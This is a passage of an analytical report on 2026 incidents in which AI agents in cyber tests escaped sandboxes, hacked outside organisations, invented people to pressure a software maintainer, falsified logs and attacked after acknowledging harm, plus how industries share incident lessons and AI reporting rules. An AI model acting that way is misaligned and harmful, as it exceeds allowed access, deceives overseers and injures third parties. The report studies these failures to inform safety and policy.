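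The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up. Another configuration error stopped the quit command from working, and the model tried to quit seven more times before the run ended. "Operational failure" fairly describes much of that incident, but the model never questioned whether it had permission to enter the systems it found, and only about 1 per cent of its reasoning raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else.

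### Looking for the cause in the training

Calling a fault "biased reasoning" describes it without explaining where it came from. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin and found no single source.

Training on simulated websites was the most obvious possible cause. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying the site was a mock-up. In one episode, it paid with a colleague's credit card. These sites were in fact mock-ups, and a model trained mostly in simulations might learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. But the behaviour became rarer as training went on, which is not what we would expect if training were rewarding it.

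There is better evidence about something Anthropic left out of training. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on some deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which its employees found much more usable, and now calls dropping those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers started from a half-trained copy that averaged 5.2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better. After more of this alignment training, the copy averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

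That comparison is persuasive because both branches started from the same point, but it rests on 12 simulated scenarios. It shows that extra training can reduce the fault, not what caused it. That may be enough for a developer to act on, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to know whether the next model will have the same fault in another form.

### The British incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same week that Anthropic reported its first three. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise consisted of 122 runs with seven models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

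In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that in several cases the outcome depended on someone's vigilance.

AISI had deliberately switched the internet on, as it usually did, so a faulty connection does not explain the incident. Its August report listed several contributing causes. The agents were persistent, nobody was monitoring the runs live, and the instructions did not forbid deceiving outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed, so an impossible task can't explain the whole incident.

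The models also differed in how often they took unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, about 3 per cent. The numbers are small, and the faulty prompts may not have been spread evenly between the models, but it is hard to attribute the difference to the open connection, since both models had it.

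In AISI's October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the obvious excuse, that Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise. Long runs overflow a model's working memory, so the model periodically continues from a summary of its work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulated environment.

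After about four of the additions, when asked directly, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But with all 16 in place, it still attacked in every sample. The rate fell only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it then attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Timing could explain why AISI's result differs from Anthropic's, in which one blunt line stopped Mythos 5 from taking its original route. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, immediately before the model's next step, whereas AISI's additions were in a summary that moved further back in the context as the model worked. Anthropic had seen a similar effect with a reminder of which systems were in scope. The reminder stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40 per cent when it was three turns old. If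 timing is the explanation, a rule in the opening instructions may have little effect by the thirtieth hour of a run.

Because a model's answers can differ from its actions, developers can't rely on interviewing it before release and asking whether various attacks would be wrong. Mythos 5 would have done well in such an interview. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks, though they could not test this without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. The problem goes beyond one model, since six of the seven they tried often attacked after acknowledging the harm.

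They also catalogued 15 kinds of clearly bad argument for regarding the maintainer as simulated. In one, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every bad argument they found pointed towards simulation, whereas honest mistakes should point in both directions more evenly. However, they may have missed some that pointed the other way, because a bad argument is easier to overlook when its conclusion is true.

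A serious difficulty with all of this work is that the follow-up experiments were simulations, so a model that treated its surroundings as fake was correct. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. Mythos 5 might have kept attacking because it recognised the simulation too. Its direct answers about harming a real person make that less likely but don't rule it out.

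### Rebuilding an incident without its supposed cause

Anthropic and AISI had complete transcripts. Most people who hear about an incident have only a news story, which may blame the wrong thing. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, offer a way to test such stories. Their system, ROGUE-AI, builds an offline copy of a reported incident and a matched control that lacks only the cause the report blames. It runs the same models in both and measures the difference:

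effect of the cause = P(harm with the cause present) − P(harm with it removed)

In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database while under orders to change nothing. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database. In the replication, the agent has to fix a bug, and running the project's tests wipes the live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the replication sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the reported cause.

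The team built 108 replications from 253 reports, and 89 per cent of the replications reproduced the harm. At least one of five current models repeated the harm in 57 of the 108, or 53 per cent. Another 23 reproduced it only with older or weaker models, and 16 did so after the team adjusted the replication, for instance by restoring a product detail or allowing more turns. Only 32 of the 108 passed the study's statistical test for the blamed cause. The rates for individual models are more informative. Each of the five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions, against at most 1 per cent in the controls.

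The researchers then tested remedies on the replications that each model failed most often, where harm occurred in 85 to 98 per cent of sessions. After every tool output, they added a note naming the hazard and its consequence, such as a warning that the tests would delete the live database. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other models did so in at most 62 per cent. With a neutral note of the same length, harm still occurred in at least 83 per cent of sessions, so the content of the warning made the difference. Stating the hazard without its consequence left the rate at 58 to 82 per cent, and repeating the rule the agent was breaking left it at 67 to 80 per cent.

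These agents mostly behaved as if they hadn't noticed the danger. A review of 164 harmful sessions found none in which the agent had named the hazard in its own text before acting. Mythos 5, by contrast, raised the possibility of harm several times and argued itself out of the concern. Some of the study's sessions look more like this. In 42 of 208 sessions, the agent could see the hazard and went ahead, and no change the researchers tried reliably stopped it. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of the 42.

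The method is also weakest on the incidents that matter most here. Of the 12 replications that never worked, three were escapes from model evaluations, where the agent had to take a step its task didn't call for. For the Hugging Face break-in, Wang and colleagues could rebuild only the agents' first step, which was to use a shared message board. Among agents that lacked a key they needed, 11 of 35 posted requests on the board when a line in the configuration listed it. When the line listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 agents posted. A rule against messaging did little, since 39 of 50 such agents posted anyway.

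### Missing security or faulty training?

People who study these incidents disagree about what is mostly to blame. One side blames missing security basics. Heidy Khlaaf's comparison with nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect their systems, fits this view, as does much of the evidence. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. In the ROGUE-AI results, differences between the replications explain 75 per cent of the variation in harm, while differences between models explain only 2 per cent.

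That last figure is weaker support than it looks, because if developers train all of their models in similar ways and the models share a fault, comparing them won't reveal it. There is also a practical objection, which is that a test can run without the internet, but an agent that books travel or maintains software usually can't, so someone eventually has to trust it with a connection. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) gives this as a reason for studying alignment, but also insists that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

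Lemieux and Abouzeid try to avoid the question of motive. They borrow a theory from criminology that an offence requires a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of anyone able to prevent it. The theory takes the offender's motives as given and focuses on who could have intervened. In their account, the developer controls the agent, the testing firm and the software platforms control the setting, and the victim guards the target. Each can take precautions without knowing why the agent acted.

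Lemieux and Abouzeid's approach is useful partly because it separates how sure we are about who acted from how sure we are about why. For the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents, they rate confidence about who acted as high and confidence about why as only medium. But their 18 incidents include only those that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and they accept that the record fits technical explanations such as reward hacking about equally well. Defenders also can't always ignore motive. Anthropic's later trial of its monitor suggests that the monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack even if it had been running, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly included an excuse.

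The choice of diagnosis has direct consequences for what a developer does next.

| Diagnosis | Fix it recommends | What the fix would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The test was not isolated | Cut the connection and keep checking that it is cut | Agents that find another way out, and agents that need the internet for their work |
| The agent thought it had permission | List the permitted targets and repeat the list during the run | Mythos 5, which sometimes attacked against an explicit instruction |
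| The agent had no way to stop | Provide a working exit without penalty, and check that tasks are solvable | AISI's agents that misbehaved on solvable tasks |
| The agent overlooked a hazard | Attach a warning that names the hazard and its consequence | Hazards nobody has foreseen, and agents that see the hazard and continue |
| Training left the model biased or reckless | Change the training, and have monitors judge actions apart from the model's excuses | Faults that appear only in situations nobody has tested |

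Both sides are often right, because an incident of this kind needs both an opening and an agent that will use it. Suppose, for illustration, that one test in a hundred has an open connection by mistake, and that the agent attacks something in 20 per cent of those tests. Then one test in 500 ends in an attack. Making either event ten times rarer reduces this to one in 5,000, and doing both reduces it to one in 50,000. This multiplication works only if the agent has no influence over whether there is an opening. OpenAI's agents did have an influence, because they found the flaws that let them out. With agents like those, a fault in training is also a security problem.

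A developer can cut a connection on the day it finds the problem, before working out why the system did it. The diagnosis matters more for later decisions. If Anthropic had kept to its July explanation, it could reasonably have treated Mythos 5 as safe once the tests were offline, and would have had little reason to re-examine the training tasks it had dropped.

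## Passing the lesson to other organisations

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve was meant to let out steam when the pressure in the cooling system rose too high, and then close. Because it stayed open, the reactor lost cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water, but one gauge seemed to show that the system was filling, so the operators turned the pumps off. After about 20 minutes they realised what was happening and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the fuel was unharmed.

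Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He asked the company to send its customers new instructions for the pumps. Another department raised a technical question about the change, and nobody settled it for months. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had looked into the event too, but it didn't alert other plants to the operators' mistake.

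Babcock & Wilcox had still not sent out the instructions on 28 March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another of the company's reactors, which was running at nearly full power. The operators misread the gauge in the same way and cut back the pumps. They took more than two hours to close the backup valve, and about half the core melted.

People noticed the problem at Davis-Besse, and Dunn diagnosed it correctly. But the people who needed his diagnosis worked for other companies, and nobody was responsible for getting it to them.

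### What the nuclear industry built

Nine months after the accident, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In a 1994 book about INPO, Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other". They had a selfish reason to police one another, because a second meltdown anywhere might have closed all their plants.

Plants send INPO accounts of equipment failures and operators' mistakes. Its analysts pick out the few that could matter elsewhere and explain them to every plant. For the most serious, they add recommendations that each plant has to address. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants inspects each site and checks whether managers have acted on the recommendations. INPO then grades the plant and shares the grade privately with the industry's chief executives. A bad grade embarrasses the owner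 in front of its peers and can raise its insurance costs.

The safety record of American nuclear plants after 1979 is good. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s, and the NRC's count of significant events fell steeply too. No American plant has repeated the Three Mile Island accident. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because over the same years the NRC tightened its rules and plants began training operators on realistic simulators.

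INPO's most embarrassing failure also happened at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. Less than a centimetre of steel lining was left to hold back the pressure. The industry had known about this kind of corrosion for years and had circulated warnings. This time the warnings had reached the plant, but its managers hadn't acted on them.

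### Two other designs

The Morris worm of 1988 exposed a simpler problem. Defenders had no reliable way to reach one another. Within about a day, programmers had worked out how to stop the worm, but many sites had disconnected from the internet to protect themselves and couldn't receive the instructions sent over it. One anonymous warning, with advice on stopping the worm, was posted in the first hours but reached almost everyone too late to help.

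CERT, which the Pentagon's research agency set up after the worm, gave administrators one phone number to call at any hour. It also took confidential reports of software flaws, told the makers, and published a warning when a fix was ready. It could not force makers to fix flaws, and some were slow to do so. Users complained that CERT was withholding information about dangerous flaws. In 2000 it adopted a policy of publishing most flaws after 45 days, whether or not a fix was ready, which gave makers a reason to fix them sooner.

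American aviation had a case similar to Davis-Besse. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early, after its crew misunderstood a controller's clearance, and hit a mountain. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

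The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report such mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read each report, call the reporter if they need more detail, and return the slip with the reporter's name on it. They send urgent hazards to the FAA and others as alerts, and publish the rest in a newsletter and a public database. A pilot who files within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. NASA has received more than two million reports. Nobody knows how many crashes the reports have prevented, and because reporting is voluntary, the counts don't reliably show how often each mistake happens.

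| Feature | INPO | CERT | Aviation reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from blame | Reports and grades stay within the industry | Reporters can stay anonymous | No fine or suspension for most honest mistakes |
| Neutral recipient | A body the plants own, separate from the regulator | A university institute | NASA, which can't punish pilots |
| Analysis sent back to users | Reports to every plant, with recommendations | Public warnings with repairs | Alerts, a newsletter and a database |
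| Power to require change | Inspections, grades and insurance costs | The threat of publication | None at NASA, but the FAA can change the rules |

Protecting people who reported incidents mattered most in aviation, where they were confessing their own mistakes. Many who wrote to CERT had less to fear because they were reporting flaws in somebody else's product. An AI developer whose agent escapes would, like a pilot, be reporting its own mistake, but with much more money at stake.

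### What AI developers have to report

Several overlapping sets of rules now apply to AI incidents, but few clearly cover a near miss in a developer's own tests, which is what an AI version of Davis-Besse would probably be.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a limit of 72 hours, and Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws define "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a billion dollars in damage.

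The fourth category does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk. Writing soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face breach met all of these conditions. It arguably met the condition about testing, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. They were less sure that the breach involved deception, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

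Later evidence on that point is mixed, since the agents rarely tried to hide from people but sometimes falsified their logs. Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, since the breach injured nobody and cost little. They also objected that, under the definition, a developer may have to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the incident is reportable, although the purpose of reporting is to get the facts to people who can investigate.

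The EU asks for much more detail than the state laws do. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice explains how. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that have signed the code must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause, whereas the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

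It is less clear whether the EU rules cover a developer's own tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that an unreleased model in a sandbox is exempt. Regulators might reply that the test moved into real-world conditions once the model reached someone else's servers.

The broadest definition of an incident comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices published on 16 October by the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). It uses the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's current name for advanced AI. Such an incident happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed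 and that compromise the limits its operator has set. It counts whether it happens in development, testing or use, and whether or not it affects an outsider. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

The agencies do not count a case as a control incident if an attacker tricked the model into misbehaving, because the model's actions are then not the primary cause. Their definition is therefore close to that of a rogue-AI incident. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the agencies were thinking especially of models that are unreleased or running with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI's were in July.

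| Rule | Deadline | Does it cover an escape during a developer's own tests? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Only if it causes serious harm or meets every condition on deception |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, from January 2027 | The same, because the definition is the same |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days for a first report | Arguable for a model that is not yet on the market |
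| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | Yes, and near misses too |

A case from October shows how much these rules differ. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, so the state laws seem unlikely to apply, but the episode looks very much like a control incident under the federal definition.

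The White House's Super Intelligence Force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. The Force is interested in a wider range of incidents than the three agencies are, including jailbreaks, in which a person tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. Until Michael's process exists, developers have no settled procedure for making these disclosures.

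### When the clock starts, and who gets told

A short deadline helps only after the developer has found the incident. In another episode Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but nearly all of it came before Anthropic detected the tip. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so even a strict deadline of that kind would have changed little. Anthropic's earliest known break-in, from January, went undiscovered until August.

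Victims may not find out on their own either. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure didn't know anyone had entered their systems until Anthropic told them. An organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion can't respond by changing its passwords or warning its customers.

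In December, Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal practices leave victims dangerously exposed. This is partly unfair, because the agencies do ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and to give outsiders a channel for reporting incidents to them. But the agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train and test agents. A small company that finds an intruder in its database has no way of knowing that the intruder is an AI, or which developer to call. Even Hugging Face, which knew that AI agents had attacked it, couldn't at first tell whose they were.

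A neutral body like CERT could help victims as well as developers. A company could send it the traces of an unexplained attack, and the body could ask all the major developers to check them against their own test records. For this to work, developers would have to keep good enough records and search them when asked.

### Why a developer might keep quiet

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA gets some protection in return, but an AI developer that reports an incident may get nothing except more legal risk. The most useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that the same details would help a plaintiff or prosecutor.

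Suppose, using invented figures, that a candid report would expose a company to $5 million in legal costs. Ten other developers each have a 5 per cent chance of suffering the same kind of incident, which would cost $20 million, and the report would let all of them prevent it. The report is then worth $10 million to the others (10 × 0.05 × $20 million), twice what it costs the company. But the company receives none of that benefit, so if it considers only its own interests, it will stay silent. More developers or worse incidents would widen the gap between the company's interests and everyone's.

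Legal protection makes organisations more willing to report incidents by reducing the legal risk of doing so. But it can also keep evidence from people harmed by an incident, who may need it to win compensation. Aviation compromises by protecting reports of honest mistakes, but not of crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI might protect reports of near misses and prompt reports of harmless escapes, while leaving companies fully liable for real damage and for anything they conceal.

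Arnold and Llerena suggest less burdensome ways to report. Laws could let companies combine and anonymise their reports of minor events. During an emergency, a company could send a short notice first and the full account later. Arnold and Llerena also want minimum standards for risk assessment, because a company that must report what it finds has an incentive to assess less.

Federal officials have begun to provide a neutral recipient for incident reports. None of the three agencies behind the October practices licenses or fines AI developers, so in that respect they resemble NASA more than the FAA. A developer would still want to know which other parts of the government could see its report. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* argues that there is enough expertise, and that the main gap is the lack of a trusted channel, agreed in advance, between the developer with the evidence,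 the independent experts who can assess it, the officials who can act and the bodies that oversee them.

Developers have mostly turned to METR and Redwood Research for independent expertise. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports criticism that companies rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations like these instead of established incident-response firms. The critics have a point about capacity. But an ordinary security firm might have concentrated on the servers, and the question OpenAI failed to ask in early July was about the agents. An investigation probably needs both kinds of expertise.

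Other developers also need to receive the analysis. Some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because those assessments could be the best source of information about unreleased models. At the federal level, more than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice about the workshop's findings, still lists sharing incident information as future work.

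Nobody in American AI regulation yet has a power like INPO's to check whether companies have acted on one another's lessons. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would create one. Developers would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then demand the information it needed to investigate, and could require security changes from all the relevant developers, including those that had no incident. A similar order to change the pump instructions at every plant like Three Mile Island would probably have prevented the meltdown there. The power to require changes would also be the most open to misuse, because an agency that misdiagnosed an incident could impose the wrong fix on every relevant developer at once.

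### Deciding which incidents are serious

Organisations can't pass on everything, so they need some way of ranking incidents. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments and developers start by agreeing on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They don't have an agreed definition yet, although researchers have proposed several scales.

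The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has a five-level scale. IST's *Q&A* (2026) separates level 3 from level 4 by whether people can still reverse what is happening. At level 3, several warning signs may have appeared together, but people can still correct the problem. At level 4, they may be losing that ability, and the system may be hiding its actions or working against its safeguards.

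The July breach is hard to place on this scale. OpenAI regained control by stopping the runs and removing the accounts its agents had created, which suggests level 3. But the agents had already harmed an outside company and got round their restrictions, both of which IST associates with level 4. Careful people could choose different levels, and if the level determined who had to be told, OpenAI would be tempted to choose the lower one.

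*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses severity and persistence to separate three degrees of loss of control: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Persistence is a useful addition, because an agent that someone can switch off in an hour poses a different problem from one that keeps running on machines nobody can find.

A scale based only on harm would be a poor guide to which incidents other organisations need to hear about. It would have ranked the 1977 Davis-Besse incident near the bottom. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* tries to avoid this problem by adding other triggers to its five-level harm scale. The theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control, for example, would trigger an international response before anyone had confirmed harm. The proposal would also record near misses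 that reveal a risk poorly controlled at other developers, however little harm they did.

NIST, NSA and CISA leave a common severity score to future work and meanwhile ask each organisation to set its own criteria. This is a reasonable way to start, but it will make reports hard to combine. A company that sees a failure once in five years may well dismiss it as a freak event. If ten companies with the same failure rate pooled their reports, they would see it about twice a year and could start looking for a common cause. To pool their reports, they need to describe the failure in the same terms.

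### How far the lessons of July travelled

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July and announced a week later that it had found three break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) urged other laboratories to do the same. Johnson lists Google and Meta among the companies that have since said their models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations.

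This is the best evidence in the 2026 record that one company's incident can teach another. Anthropic acted within two days, without a law, a regulator or an equivalent of INPO, whereas the nuclear industry failed to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse in 18 months. It may have helped that AI companies keep transcripts of their tests, which they can search as soon as they know what to look for.

But this route depended on publicity. OpenAI made its disclosure five days after Hugging Face had announced the attack, so at least part of the story was going to come out anyway. If the victim had been one of the organisations that never noticed an intruder, other developers might have heard nothing. A quieter disclosure might not have worked either, since there is little sign that Anthropic's account of a sandbox escape in April changed how anyone else ran their tests.

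The UK AI Security Institute's experience is harder to reconcile with the hope that organisations learn from each other's incidents. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, the institute was still running a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately left open. Staff stopped the exercise only because they noticed suspicious traffic of their own.

By 21 July anyone could read that agents in a hacking test had attacked an outside company to achieve their goal. That was a good reason to watch such tests live, but nobody was watching the institute's. In the institute's defence, OpenAI's announcement was about agents escaping from a closed environment. The institute's team had chosen an open one, so it had no sandbox to check. Anthropic's announcement, which described agents attacking strangers over an ordinary internet connection, came two days too late. A week is also a short time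 for a public body to change how it works. But few organisations were better placed to understand the news, so a smaller one with less expertise would probably have missed the lesson too.

More detail from OpenAI might have helped. In July Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the company's announcement had left open, including whether it had seen similar incidents before. It had seen some in May and June, but outsiders didn't learn the details until August. Under the agencies' October definition, the takeover of an internal server on 26 June would count as a control incident in its own right. If OpenAI had told other organisations within 15 days of its 27 June alert, they would have heard by 12 July, 16 days before the British exercise was halted. The institute would have had more than twice as long to consider the information, though we can't know whether it would have changed anything.

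OpenAI was able to report the flaw in Artifactory promptly because the computer industry has spent the decades since the Morris worm building channels for reporting software flaws. No comparable channel existed for reporting that a group of agents had organised themselves and taken over a server. Similarly, in 1977 the stuck valve was easier to deal with than the operators' misunderstanding of it.

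The October practices are a first attempt to write down lessons of this other kind. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to limit communication between agents to intended channels, to state the boundaries of a task clearly, and to verify containment before restarting. Each practice addresses something that went wrong at OpenAI or Anthropic. They published the practices 87 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for three agencies working together.

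How much this advice helps depends largely on whether developers follow it, and no inspectors check whether they do. Johnson reports that the agencies warned against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Earlier the same month, METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because their tests produce more data than people can read.

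## Getting institutions to act on a warning

Acting on an incident report usually means spending money, delaying a product or restricting a powerful industry, and institutions often put this off even when they understand the danger. The managers of Davis-Besse had years of warnings about acid corrosion before workers found the hole in their reactor. Political scientists have tried to work out when warnings do lead to such action, mostly by studying what governments do after disasters.

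### How a disaster changes policy

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, 17 months after the accident. The Act made shipowners liable for much more of the damage and required tankers in American waters to have double hulls by 2015.

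The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the Exxon Valdez oil spill as an example of a focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, sets out his definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn about it at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance whether one will change anything.

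The term comes from John Kingdon, who in 1984 described policymaking as three streams that mostly flow separately. The streams are problems competing for attention, solutions that officials and campaigners have worked out, and politics, such as who holds office and what voters seem to want. A disaster pushes one problem ahead of the others, and a law can pass if a solution and willing politicians are available at that moment. The opportunity usually lasts only while the public and the news media are paying attention to the disaster. That is rarely long enough to design a policy from scratch, so groups that already have one drafted tend to decide what happens.

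Germany's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident shows how much this preparation matters. In autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of Germany's reactors. Within days of the accident in March 2011, it ordered the oldest ones offline, and by the summer parliament had voted to close all the reactors by 2022. Nothing had gone wrong at a German plant, but Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement, a Green party that had served in government, and an earlier phase-out law to go back to. In France, where nuclear power had broader support, the reactors kept running.

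So a foreign accident can produce a drastic policy if people at home are ready to use it. The German case also shows that a strong reaction isn't necessarily well aimed, since a tsunami had caused the Japanese accident and German reactors faced no comparable danger.

Many disasters attract attention without leading to change. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of American school shootings, after which each side promotes its own account of the problem and blocks the other side's solution. They also warn that a new law doesn't prove anyone has learned something, since many laws just give more money to existing programmes. They distinguish instrumental learning, which improves the tools a government already uses, from social learning, which changes its understanding of the problem. OpenAI's repair of 5 July was instrumental in much the same sense, because it dealt only with the server.

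The Hugging Face breach fits parts of Birkland's definition well. It was sudden, it harmed a particular company, and the public learned of OpenAI's role a day after OpenAI did. But nobody was hurt, so people had to be persuaded mainly by what the breach revealed. It also soon stopped looking rare, as Anthropic and others disclosed incidents. This may have helped, because DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that single events seldom create an opportunity for change, which comes as experience of a problem accumulates.

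### Do organisations learn more from failure?

An AI company can change how it runs its tests without waiting for a law. The best-known statistical evidence on how organisations respond to their own failures comes from *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), which studied companies and government programmes that launch rockets into orbit. Failure in that industry is fairly common and almost impossible to hide. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, 426 of which failed.

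They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with other factors. In simplified form, their model was:

log-odds that the next launch fails = a + b × (past successes) + c × (past failures) + other factors

Madsen and Desai found that organisations with more past failures were less likely to fail next time, which they interpret as learning. They found little sign of this effect for past successes. They estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. If these rates stayed constant, organisations would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learned from a success in about eight months.

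NASA responded very differently to two space shuttle launches in which insulating foam broke off. In 2002 foam damaged one of Atlantis's booster rockets during launch. The mission went ahead normally, and NASA did little to follow up. A few months later foam broke off during the launch of Columbia, which was destroyed on its way home with seven people aboard. Investigators went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. Desai attributed the difference to NASA classing the first flight as a success and the second as a failure (University of Colorado Denver announcement, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

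If organisations learn mainly from disasters, early rogue-AI incidents may teach defenders little, because those incidents are expected to be mild. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits this pattern, since it changed very little after the sightings of May and June but a great deal after the breach of an outside company.

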